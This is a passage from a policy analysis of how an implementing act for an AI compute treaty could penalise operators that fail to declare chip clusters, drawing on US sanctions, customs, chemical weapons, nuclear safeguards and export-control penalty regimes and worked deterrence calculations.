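The act could prevent that last result by treating the violation as continuing until the operator declares the cluster, and starting the limitation period only then. American sanctions law is similar. The *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024), from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), explains that Congress has extended the limit for sanctions violations from five years to ten, counted from the "latest date of the violation". The extension did not revive violations whose time limit had already expired, so it is better to put a long period in an implementing act from the start than to add one after a scandal.

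Treating the failure to declare as a continuing violation doesn't help if the company dismantles its cluster and the agency learns about it eleven years later. To cover that case, the limitations period has to start at discovery. Customs law does this for fraud. Under Title 19 of the U.S. Code, the government has five years from the violation if the importer was negligent, but five years from discovery if the importer committed fraud. Time during which somebody conceals the property doesn't count. A discovery rule could expose a company to a penalty decades later, when the witnesses have died and the managers have changed. In *Gabelli*, Chief Justice Roberts cited a statute that limits this risk by giving the government six years from when it knew or should have known the facts, but never more than ten years from the act itself. He also noted that some statutes identify the official whose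 knowledge starts the period. An implementing act would need to do the same, since an electricity regulator might know about a large new power connection long before the agency that keeps the register.

A longer period also raises the chance of detection, so a smaller fine is enough to deter. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden cluster has a 4% chance of being detected each year after the breach. The chance of detection is then about 18% over five years and 34% over ten. For a gain of $1 billion, the minimum fine falls from $5.4 billion to $3 billion, ignoring the delay before the company pays it.

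Congress is considering a longer limitation period for export control violations, though without a discovery rule. One bill, *Ten-Year Statute of Limitations for Export Control Violations*, would allow ten years from the date of the violation. A House committee approved it 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 8202*, 2026). Senators introduced their own ten-year bill on 7 August (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). Neither bill uses the phrase "latest date", so a company charged with a long concealment could argue that the ten years started when the concealment did.

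### Missing records as a separate offence

Suppose a chip maker's sales records show that it delivered 120,000 H100s to a company that has declared only 80,000 and has no papers for the rest. If the only offence is failing to declare a cluster, the agency has to prove that the other 40,000 chips were together in one place, but it would have used the missing papers to prove that.

An implementing act should therefore require operators to record when they bought each chip, where they installed it and to whom they transferred it, and should make failure to keep these records an offence even if nobody ever finds a hidden cluster. The Bank Secrecy Act similarly requires people to keep records as well as file reports. The majority in *Bittner* expressly left open whether record-keeping violations accrue per account, so drafters would have to specify the unit for this offence as well. The most sensible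 unit seems to be each chip the operator can't account for. At $10,000 each, the 40,000 missing chips would cost the company $400 million. That is far less than a $10 billion fine for concealment, so deliberately destroying records should carry the same maximum fine as hiding a cluster.

Operators need to keep their records for at least as long as the agency can bring a case. When Congress extended the limit for sanctions violations to ten years, OFAC extended its record-keeping period from five years to ten to match. In *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025), OFAC responded to two objections. One commenter wanted more time to acquire storage, and OFAC replied that companies had known about the new limit since April 2024 and had been given six months before the rule took effect. Another pointed out that European anti-money-laundering law requires banks to delete transaction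 records after five years because they contain personal data. OFAC accepted that the two rules might conflict and said it considers such conflicts when assessing an apparent violation. The conflict should be smaller for chip records, since serial numbers and rack locations contain little personal data.

The retention period for a chip's records should start when the operator disposes of the chip. If it started at purchase and lasted five years, an operator could legally destroy the invoice for a chip still running in its sixth year.

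Companies would object that such a law punishes clerical error. An operator with 120,000 chips and three records for each would maintain 360,000 records. If one record in a thousand contained a mistake, a fine of $10,000 per mistake would total $3.6 million, even if every chip was where it should be. Fines like that would make companies fear the agency without making the register much more accurate.

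Customs law addresses this objection by not treating clerical errors and mistakes of fact as violations unless they form part of a pattern of negligent conduct. Unintentional repetition of an initial error by an electronic system doesn't count as a pattern. Under these rules, a company whose inventory program copied one mistyped serial number into eight quarterly declarations would owe no penalty. Errors that do amount to negligence fall under the lowest tier of penalties.

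A false statement or omission must also be "material", meaning roughly that it matters to the government's decision. An implementing act would have to define this in numbers, and a percentage alone would be dangerous because a large operator could hide dozens of clusters that a small company would have to declare. If errors of 1% were treated as immaterial, an operator with 120,000 chips could omit 1,200 of them, which is 75 times the threshold in the MIRI draft. The test also needs an absolute limit, so that an omission is always material if the missing chips could form a covered cluster on their own.

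That limit would be strict for a large operator, so companies also need time to correct mistakes. Under the customs rules for several trade agreements, an importer who promptly and voluntarily corrects a false claim about where goods came from, and pays any duty owed, faces no penalty. For the agreements with Singapore and Australia, any correction period the Treasury sets must be at least a year. A year is too long for a register that states update every 90 days. The 14 days that the 2024 American proposal allowed for completing a filing would be closer to the right length.

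The right to correct a mistake should also end once the company knows that the agency is investigating. Otherwise, a company could hide a cluster, wait for the agency's first letter and then call the omission an error. Customs law reduces penalties for importers who disclose a violation before a formal investigation begins or before they know about the investigation, and an importer who claims not to have known must prove it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a person with a reasonable excuse for an honest mistake escapes the penalty only if the corrected report is accurate for every account, a condition that would suit a register of chips.

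## Penalties in chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards acts

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states already do for chemicals roughly what an AI agreement would have them do for chips. The treaty, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires each state to declare the sites on its territory that handle certain chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Private companies own many of these sites, so states have passed implementing acts that require companies to report to the government. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of the declared sites to check the reports.

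### The American act of 1998

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, has two levels of civil penalty. As printed in the U.S. Code, the penalty for obstructing an inspection is up to $25,000, and each further day of obstruction is a separate violation. The penalty for failing to keep a record, submit a report or give access to records is up to $5,000 per violation, and the Code does not count each further day as a separate violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719*, the enforcement rule for companies, defines "report" to include declarations, so a company that never declares a factory faces only the lower penalty.

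Inflation adjustments have nearly doubled both amounts. Part 719 still prints $25,000 and $5,000, but the Commerce Department's current table, eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, puts them at $48,119 and $9,624. These 2025 figures still apply. The 2026 adjustment required price data for October 2025, which officials could not produce because of a government shutdown. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

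If a law on compute clusters used the current penalty amounts, the company in the standing example would owe at most $76,992 for its eight missed declarations. It takes in that much revenue every six seconds. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, it would expect to pay about $7,700 for a gain of $1 billion.

The agency might have more success with the record-keeping offence. The act covers failure to keep "any record" that the regulations require. If the regulations required a separate record for each chip, a company that kept none for its 120,000 chips could owe $1.15 billion. The company would argue that it had failed only once, by not keeping an inventory, and the Supreme Court left a similar question open in *Bittner*.

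### Wilfulness and the size of the penalty

The act also makes it a crime to "knowingly" violate the same provisions, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Since even the civil offence requires wilfulness, the civil and criminal penalties cover almost the same conduct, and neither would apply to a company that had honestly lost track of a cluster. The main advantage of a civil case is that the government only has to convince an administrative law judge that the violation more likely than not occurred.

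A criminal fine could be much larger than the civil penalty. According to a footnote in Part 719, the general rules on criminal fines allow a fine for a felony to be based on the gain or loss from the offence. Failing to report, however, carries at most a year in prison, which makes it a misdemeanour, and prosecutors are rarely keen to pursue a long misdemeanour case against a company with excellent lawyers.

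The one-year maximum prison sentence for deliberately failing to file a declaration also looks short compared with another penalty in the same act. An official who wilfully discloses a company's protected information without permission can go to prison for up to five years. Strong protection for trade secrets probably makes companies more willing to report, and operators of compute clusters would want it too, but it is hard to see why the maximum sentence for leaking a declaration should be five times as long.

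In setting a civil penalty, the judge must consider how serious the violation was, how culpable the violator was, and whether it had violated the act before. The judge must also consider the violator's ability to pay, the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business, whether it has an internal compliance programme, and "such other matters as justice may require". These factors suit a small chemical firm that might struggle to pay, but they make little difference to a very rich company, because the judge can't exceed the maximum penalty however much the company can afford.

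The list omits the violator's gain and its chance of escaping detection, which together determine the minimum fine. A judge could consider the gain under "other matters", but again only up to $9,624. Courts should also be careful about giving credit for a compliance programme. A company that hid 120,000 chips for two years would probably have a large compliance department with impressive manuals, and the law should give it no discount for them.

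Congress tied the fine to the offender's gain for a more serious offence. Part 719 describes a provision under which a person convicted of a chemical weapons offence may be fined up to twice the gross profits from it. The same rule would allow a $2 billion fine in the standing example, which would be just enough to deter if the authorities caught half of offenders. Congress chose a small fixed sum for missing reports, perhaps because it was thinking of companies that forget to file rather than companies that hide factories.

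### Why obstruction can cost more than omission

The table uses current American figures to compare the most the company could owe for hiding its cluster with the most it could owe for declaring the cluster but refusing to let inspectors in.

| What the company does | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Never declares the cluster and misses eight reports | $76,992 |
| Declares the cluster and keeps inspectors out for two days | $96,238 |
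| Declares the cluster and keeps inspectors out for 30 days | $1.44 million |
| Declares the cluster and keeps inspectors out for two years | $35.1 million |

A company that wants to keep inspectors out therefore does better not to declare its site. Inspectors won't ask to visit a site they don't know about, so the company can't commit the offence of refusing an inspection, which carries the larger fine. The convention lets one state request a challenge inspection on another's territory, but the requesting state would need some reason to suspect the site.

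The definition of obstruction is also broad. Under the State Department's *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (eCFR, 1999), a company that admits inspectors but refuses to provide a required sample may be liable for obstruction. The equivalent at a data centre might be refusing to open a server so inspectors can read the serial numbers on its chips. An operator that had declared every chip could owe $48,119 a day over a dispute about one server, while an operator that had declared nothing owed $9,624 a quarter.

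One reason to punish obstruction heavily is that keeping inspectors waiting at a gate immediately embarrasses the state. Another is that each day of delay gives the company more time to move or destroy evidence, and a daily penalty gives it a reason to let the inspectors in. Most missing reports in the chemical industry are probably just late, but a law on compute clusters has to deal with companies that might leave out a site because they don't want it inspected.

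Extending the daily clause to undeclared clusters would remove the advantage of hiding them, since two years of concealment would then cost as much as two years of obstruction. But the $35.1 million total would still be too small. To reach the $10 billion minimum fine for a one-in-ten chance of detection, the daily maximum would have to be about 285 times higher.

### The British act and other national laws

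Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a person who fails "without reasonable excuse" to comply with a requirement to provide information commits a crime, even if the failure wasn't wilful. This would cover the operator that lost track of a cluster, unless it had a good explanation. A magistrates' court can impose a fine up to a fixed limit, but the act sets no maximum for a conviction in a higher court. In principle, a British court could fine the company in the standing example $10 billion, although the prosecution would have to meet the criminal standard of proof.

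A knowingly false or misleading statement is a separate offence. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* (Jersey Law, 1998), which adapts the British act for the island, sets a maximum of two years in prison for such a statement but only a fine for failing to comply. An operator with something to hide would therefore risk a lighter penalty by ignoring a request than by lying in reply. A law on compute clusters could remove this incentive by setting the same maximum sentence for deliberate silence as for a false declaration.

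Britain also makes it harder for companies to escape the duty by staying just below a threshold. The convention sets minimum quantities for declaring individual sites, but Britain has no minimum for reporting chemicals in the convention's second and third schedules, which list those with more civilian uses. The government adds up the smaller quantities and sends the OPCW national totals. A similar rule for chips would require a short report from operators below the cluster threshold. A company that split its chips among several small sites would still have to report each site, and officials could notice that the same company owned all of them. The rule would need some lower limit, because requiring reports from every hobbyist with one chip would be excessive.

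For plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, the duty to notify also covers activity in any of the previous three calendar years. A similar rule for compute clusters would still apply to an operator that moved its chips just before a deadline.

Britain had its law ready before the convention took effect, and 132 organisations filed declarations on the broadest category of chemicals in 1997. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) dates the first detailed rules for American companies to 30 December 1999, 32 months after the convention took effect. The MIRI draft would allow 120 days for the first register of compute clusters, so a state as slow as the United States would have to compile it without any penalty for companies that failed to declare.

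The Government of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* includes a section on continuing offences, a principle the American act applies only to obstruction. Australia has used inspections to deal with late reports. *Output 1.5*, from the 2021–22 annual reporting of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), describes a plant in Melbourne that repeatedly reported late. ASNO inspected the plant under its national powers, and the problem was resolved. For a company that is merely disorganised, an inspection may work as well as a fine. It would also worry a company that had hidden something at the site, perhaps more than a $9,624 penalty would.

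### The American act on nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. An Additional Protocol to a state's safeguards agreement gives the agency more information about civil nuclear activities and wider access to sites. The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 imposed duties on companies to implement the American protocol.

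The inflation table lists a single maximum of $39,106 for violations of this act, so a missing report appears to have the same limit as a refusal to let inspectors in. This improves on the chemical weapons act because an operator would have less reason to hide a site rather than bar inspectors from it. Eight missed reports would cost up to $312,848 if each counted as one violation. This is about four times the amount under the chemical weapons act, but the company in the standing example would still earn it in 25 seconds.

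The nuclear rule also keeps the weakest part of the earlier chemical weapons rule, the wilfulness requirement. Under eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings*, a company breaks the law only if it wilfully refuses access or wilfully fails to report. Congress passed the two acts eight years apart but barely changed the wording.

The United States took even longer to put this treaty into practice. It signed the protocol in June 1998, the Senate approved it in March 2004, and the Commerce Department published draft regulations in July 2008. The department also began building an electronic reporting system in 2004, which it expected to take about two years and cost $2 million. When managers stopped the project in January 2008, they had spent about $1.6 million, and a consultant found it only 35% complete. *Issues Related to the Bureau of Industry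 and Security's Budget and Responsibilities* (2008), by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, documents these delays and reports that officials expected to submit the first declaration on time with paper forms, which they described as laborious. Paper forms would be even harder to use for a register of compute clusters that listed each chip's serial number and that states had to update every 90 days.

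### Few penalties on record

A search for civil penalty orders under the American chemical weapons act found none. Some cases may have ended without publicity, since the Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a letter of intent to charge and discuss a settlement before formal proceedings begin. But the government would probably have wanted other companies to hear about any large penalty for an undeclared factory.

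Britain brought its first prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act twelve years after passing it. As Outsourcing-Pharma's *Directors prosecuted under Chemical Weapons Act* (2008) reports, Organic Intermediates had made more than a tonne of a controlled chemical, used in antihistamines, without telling the government. Prosecutors couldn't charge the company because it had gone into liquidation in 2004, so they charged two directors under a provision that makes directors liable if an offence is attributable to their neglect.

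One of them, Simon Knowles, contested the case. The magistrates found him guilty of three offences, fined him £4,000 and ordered him to pay £6,000 towards the prosecution's costs. Colin Stott pleaded guilty at the first opportunity and was fined £2,750 with £2,000 in costs. These sums show that an unlimited maximum fine may mean little in practice, especially when prosecutors bring the case in a magistrates' court. The liability of directors for neglect is a more useful model, because it allowed prosecutors to pursue the people who ran the company when the company could no longer pay, without having to prove that anyone had planned to deceive the government.

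American officials have also found violations and then done little about them. Within seven days of a shipment, exporters of certain chemicals must submit a certificate describing how the buyer will use them. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The Export Licensing Process for Chemical and Biological Commodities is Generally Working* (2005) reports that between fiscal years 2002 and 2004, the bureau's treaty compliance staff found 13 cases in which companies had not submitted a certificate, and referred them all to the bureau's enforcement office.

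The enforcement office had no record of one referral. It had opened nine investigations and closed three, but when the inspectors asked, it decided that it had closed two of those too early. The other six were still open. The compliance staff feared that exporters had concluded that nobody enforced the rule. Export regulations cover these certificates, so the cases are not direct evidence of how the penalties in the 1998 act work. However, the same bureau investigates companies that fail to declare chemical plants.

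Three years later, the same inspector general found that spending on the treaty compliance office had fallen 43%, from $5.7 million in 2005 to an estimated $3.3 million in 2008. The bureau had spent the money on other national security programmes, as Congress allowed. Managers reported that every declaration and inspection under the chemical weapons treaty had still been on time, but an office can meet its deadlines while doing less to look for companies that never file. If a similar cut reduced the chance of finding a hidden cluster proportionally, from 10% to 5.7%, the fine needed to offset a $1 billion gain would rise from $10 billion to $17.5 billion.

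### Good compliance or weak detection

The small number of penalties could mean that companies comply, and British officials think so. At the time of the 2008 prosecution, the business minister, Malcolm Wicks, described Britain's record as very good and mentioned around 400 firms that routinely met the requirements. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records about 350 organisations that provide information. Britain filed all its declarations on time, and the OPCW completed five inspections in 2025 with no unresolved issues. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had marked the completion of 100 industry inspections by January 2009.

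Chemical companies also have little reason to skip a report. At a detection probability of one in ten, the American penalty of $9,624 costs a company $962 on average, which is enough to deter it if skipping the report saves less. For a company that makes antihistamine ingredients, the saving may be a few hours of an employee's time. The company in the standing example would gain about a million times $962 by hiding its cluster. Even if every chemical company reported honestly, that would be very weak evidence that similar fines would work for compute clusters.

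The record is also consistent with the authorities rarely finding undeclared plants. The routine inspections in the British report are visits to sites whose owners have already told the government what they do. Three of the five inspections in 2025 were at sites producing discrete organic chemicals, a category that includes most carbon compounds. Sixty-six organisations declared such production that year, so even among these only about one in 22 received a visit, assuming one site for each. A company that had never declared its plant wouldn't be on the list from which the OPCW chose sites to inspect.

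The number of organisations declaring discrete organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. Most of the decline probably reflects plants that closed or moved abroad. But the count would also fall if companies kept making the chemicals and stopped declaring them. To tell which had happened, officials would have to compare the register with other sources, such as customs data or suppliers' sales records.

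Good compliance seems the more likely explanation for most of the chemical industry, mainly because companies gain so little by hiding. The 13 missing export certificates suggest that officials also sometimes know about violations and don't punish them. None of this is evidence that the penalties deter anyone. A $5,000 maximum that nobody pays may have no effect on companies that would have filed their reports anyway.

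A law on compute clusters could at least produce better evidence. The British act requires the government to report to Parliament every year on how the act is working, but the 2025 report has no figures for late, missing or corrected declarations, or for investigations and prosecutions. An implementing act could require all of these figures. The American inspector general argued in 2005 that information about the outcome of investigations helps show other members of the convention that the United States enforces it. Rival states would want similar evidence that a register of compute clusters was being enforced, and they might find a few well-documented penalties more reassuring than ten years of reports that recorded no violations.

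## Penalties in export-control law

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil fine for each violation depends on the value of the goods. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets it at $300,000 or twice "the value of the transaction that is the basis of the violation", whichever is greater. eCFR gives the inflation-adjusted fixed sum as $374,474, which, like the $9,624 maximum for an undeclared chemical plant, is a 2025 figure that still applies. Because the export-control maximum rises with the value of the transaction, the Bureau of Industry and Security was able to obtain about $252 million from a single exporter in February 2026.

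The act also avoids the main weakness of the chemical weapons and nuclear acts, because its civil clause doesn't mention intent. Prosecutors must prove wilfulness only to obtain a criminal fine of up to $1 million or, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil clause also covers failure to meet a reporting or record-keeping requirement, which is an offence in its own right. A company that has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence must also report any material change as soon as a reasonably prudent person would notice it. In a register of clusters, a similar rule would require an operator that truthfully declared 80,000 chips to report another 40,000 installed the following week.

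### How the bureau sets a penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* describes how its Office of Export Enforcement settles cases. The office first decides whether to seek a fine. It often closes cases involving isolated, good-faith mistakes with a letter. In somewhat more serious cases, it can require training and other compliance measures, backed by the threat of an export ban.

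If the office seeks a fine, its director decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much harm the violation did or could have done to national security and foreign policy. The base penalty depends on that decision and on whether the company reported itself.

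| | The company disclosed the violation | The bureau learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the transaction value |
| Egregious | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to the statutory maximum |

The transaction value normally comes from invoices, shipping papers or customs declarations. If these don't establish it, the office can consider the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the company. For leased goods, it generally uses the value of the lease.

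The office then adjusts the base penalty. Concealment, ignored warnings, the involvement of senior managers and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation the company has found all count against it. Prompt corrective action and exceptional cooperation count in its favour. A compliance programme can count either way. This is better than the chemical weapons act's approach, because the programme counts against a company whose compliance staff found the problem and whose managers then hid it.

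Having no compliance programme can also increase a penalty. Lambda Research, an American company that makes optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million in October 2026 over 66 alleged violations. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), the company's lack of written procedures and trained staff increased the penalty. Even so, the settlement was only about $30,000 per violation, or 8% of the fixed sum.

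The office may reduce a fine if the government would probably have granted a licence for the export. Copying this mitigating factor into a law on compute clusters would be a mistake, because an operator could then ask for a lower fine on the grounds that its undeclared cluster was doing nothing forbidden. The register exists to show rival states every large cluster, including the harmless ones, and an inspector can't know that a cluster is harmless until somebody declares it.

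Neither the base nor the final penalty can exceed the statutory maximum. If the base penalty is already at the maximum, further evidence of concealment or of lying by managers cannot increase the penalty, although it may stop the office from reducing the penalty.

### What exporters have paid

The $252 million case concerned Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. It shipped machines called ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC, a Chinese chip maker on the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that exporters often need a licence to supply. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 shipments worth about $126 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes the penalty as the maximum the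 statute allows and the second-highest in the bureau's history.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the bureau held that assembling and testing American machines in Korea, with few or no foreign parts, did not make them foreign. The company still paid the maximum penalty. An operator that misread the definition of a cluster couldn't count on leniency either, though the legal-news site Mondaq reports that maximum penalties are uncommon and that settlements are often for much less.

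The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million in sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). Half the transaction value is the highest base penalty for a self-disclosed case that isn't egregious, but regulators could have reached the same figure by starting higher and reducing the penalty for cooperation. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch also avoided criminal prosecution after cooperating.

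The fixed sum matters more when sales are small. Plexon, a Texas company, exported eight brain-recording systems, together worth about $180,000, to a Chinese military medical academy without a licence. Twice that is only about $360,000, but the fixed sum allows a penalty of up to $374,474 per export, or about $3 million for all eight. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* reports a penalty of $1.7 million, which the bureau suspended for five years. Plexon will owe nothing if it completes an external audit and commits no more violations.

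Two other small exporters agreed to penalties of more than twice the value of their goods. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. An Ohio company, Container Manufacturing, sent parts for can-making machinery to Russia. When its bank refused to process the payments, the company asked the customer whether a partner could reissue the orders in its own name. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* suggests that two knowing violations may explain the size of the company's penalty.

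| Company | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
| Californian brush maker | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2 |
| Container Manufacturing | $265,000 | $1 million | 3.8 |
| Plexon | $180,000 | $1.7 million, suspended | 9.4 |

A few large cases account for most of the penalty totals. In July 2025, the bureau fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations the bureau linked to nuclear weapons work. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* puts civil penalties for that fiscal year at $108 million across 53 actions. The other 52 averaged about $250,000, a negligible amount for a very rich company.

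The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business". Gneezy and Rustichini found the same danger in the Haifa day-care centres. Kessler said that attitudes had changed dramatically, and Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that combined civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But larger penalties don't prove that companies now behave differently, and Kessler had reason to be optimistic because he was asking Congress for more money.

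A fine of twice the transaction value can deter an exporter because profit is usually only part of the price. If profit were a hypothetical 30% of the price, Applied Materials would have gained about $38 million, and the expected fine at the maximum rate would have exceeded that gain if the chance of detection was above 15%. At Bosch's rate of half the transaction value, the chance would have to be above 60%. The gain from hiding a cluster has no such link to the price of the hardware, because it depends on how the company uses the chips.

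Cases about AI chips have moved slowly. In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments issued an unusual public statement about their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips (Department of Justice, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* (2026), Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site the next month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still under way when the statement appeared. An agency with a register of clusters would do better to receive sales records routinely than to request them only once it suspects a company.

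### Fines for a missing report

The closest case to an undeclared cluster is an unreported investment. Since January 2025, the Treasury has required American investors to report certain investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested about $92,478 in a Shanghai robotics and AI company. Amidi didn't report the investment, and the Treasury found it through its own monitoring. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports a $200,000 penalty, the first under the programme.

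The investment itself was apparently legal, so the fine punished only the failure to report it. The Treasury fined the American parent for what its foreign fund had done, an approach that would help against operators that put their chips in a subsidiary with no other assets. The Treasury hasn't explained how it arrived at $200,000. The fine is 2.16 times the investment, so it can't have come from a cap of twice the transaction value alone. If the Treasury chose a round sum, eight similar fines would cost the company in the standing example $1.6 million. If it scaled the fine to the investment, one fine at the same ratio to the price of the company's chips would be $8.1 billion.

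American companies must also report requests to take part in certain foreign boycotts. The maximum civil penalty in the boycott law, as reproduced by LegalFix, uses the same formula as the Export Control Reform Act, with a base sum of $300,000 or twice the transaction value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's separate guidelines for these cases, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 766*, also cover failures to keep boycott-related records. A boycott request often arrives in a purchase order or contract, so the government has a transaction to value. If the request came in a tender and the company never bid, there may be no sale, and the limit is probably the fixed sum.

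Laws for collecting statistics set much lower maximum penalties. The Commerce Department's penalty table in the eCFR lists a maximum of $1,740 for each day that an export filing is late, up to $17,412. An exporter reaches that limit after about ten days, so further delay adds no penalty. A company that doesn't answer the Bureau of Economic Analysis's surveys of international investment faces a penalty of between $5,911 and $59,114. The upper figure is too small for a cluster, but having a minimum is worth copying because it would stop a government from protecting a favoured company with a token fine.

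### Why a hidden cluster has no transaction value

Suppose a legislature copied the Export Control Reform Act's penalty clause into a law on compute clusters. The company in the standing example deliberately hid its chips and told nobody, so its case is egregious and the base penalty can reach the statutory maximum. Each violation is a failure to file a report, which involves no transaction, so the fixed sum of $374,474 per violation applies. The maximum penalty for eight missed reports is therefore $2,995,792.

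Plexon faced the same maximum for its eight exports. Twice the value of the 120,000 hidden chips would be $7.5 billion, 2,500 times that maximum.

The agency could argue that buying the chips was the transaction. The company would answer that the purchase was legal and that the violation, its failure to file, came months later. The market-value provision in the bureau's guidelines wouldn't settle the dispute, because it only explains how to value a transaction once one has been identified.

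If a careless omission isn't egregious, the base penalty is "up to the transaction value", which might be zero. A 2015 proposed version of the guidelines, available on GovInfo, included a third kind of base penalty, the "applicable schedule amount". The current guidelines don't include it, although a schedule of fixed amounts would suit violations with no transaction value.

A bill before the U.S. Congress would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value without solving this problem. A House committee approved it 44 to 0 on 22 April, the same day as the bill for a ten-year limitation period (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A Senate version went to the Banking Committee in June (BillTrack50, 2026), and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) still described the legislation as pending in September.

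In testimony published by the Department of Commerce (2026), an official called the present penalties "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and compared them with the larger ones in arms-export law. Goetz (2025) gives the arms-export maximum as $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value, so the two laws differ only in the fixed sum. The bill would raise the limit for eight missed reports to $9.6 million, which is still trivial for the company in the running example. If the law also assigned a value to undeclared chips, the bill's multiple of transaction value would allow a fine of $15 billion, more than the $10 billion needed to deter the company when the chance of detection is one in ten.

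The bureau's newest rule on AI chips will require it to value violations that involve no sale of hardware. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can need a new authorisation if their owner starts serving such customers. The bureau would probably base the fine on the fees those customers paid, as it does with leases. If a data centre gave an affiliated company free access, the bureau would have to estimate the value of that access.

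The rule also shows how a fine for failing to report could be based on a transaction. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports. An exporter that skipped the report would arguably lose the exclusion, making the shipment an unlicensed export, and the full value of the chips would count towards the fine.

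An implementing act could similarly make it illegal to buy or install chips for a covered cluster without declaring them. The $3.75 billion purchase would then be part of the offence. The rule wouldn't cover chips the company bought before the act took effect, or chips it bought for a declared site and later moved to a secret one. Malaysia may soon face such cases, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

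### Putting a value on undeclared chips

The implementing act could more simply drop the word "transaction" and set the maximum as a multiple of the value of the undeclared hardware. The drafters would then have to define that value. The table applies three definitions to the standing example. It assumes, for illustration, that the same computing capacity costs half as much after two years and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The last column gives the lowest detection probability at which a fine of twice the value would offset a $1 billion gain.

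| Definition of value | Value of the hidden chips | Twice the value | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $3.75 billion | $7.5 billion | 13% |
| Replacement cost after two years | $1.875 billion | $3.75 billion | 27% |
| Rental value over two years | $4.2 billion | $8.4 billion | 12% |

The purchase price is the easiest to prove, because the seller also has the invoice. But some large operators design their own chips and pay a manufacturer only to make them, which costs much less than buying similar chips from Nvidia. Others lease their chips, and a subsidiary may buy them from its parent at a price the parent chooses. The price also doesn't change with time, so a company that has hidden a cluster for a month faces the same maximum as one that has hidden it for five years.

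Replacement cost is what an operator would have to pay for the same capacity on the open market. It applies equally to chips a company makes and chips it buys, and it ignores the prices related companies charge each other. But computing power usually gets cheaper, so the fine would shrink while the company failed to declare the cluster. The act could prevent this by using the highest replacement cost at any time during the violation. A treaty that restricted the sale of AI chips might also leave no open market from which to take a price.

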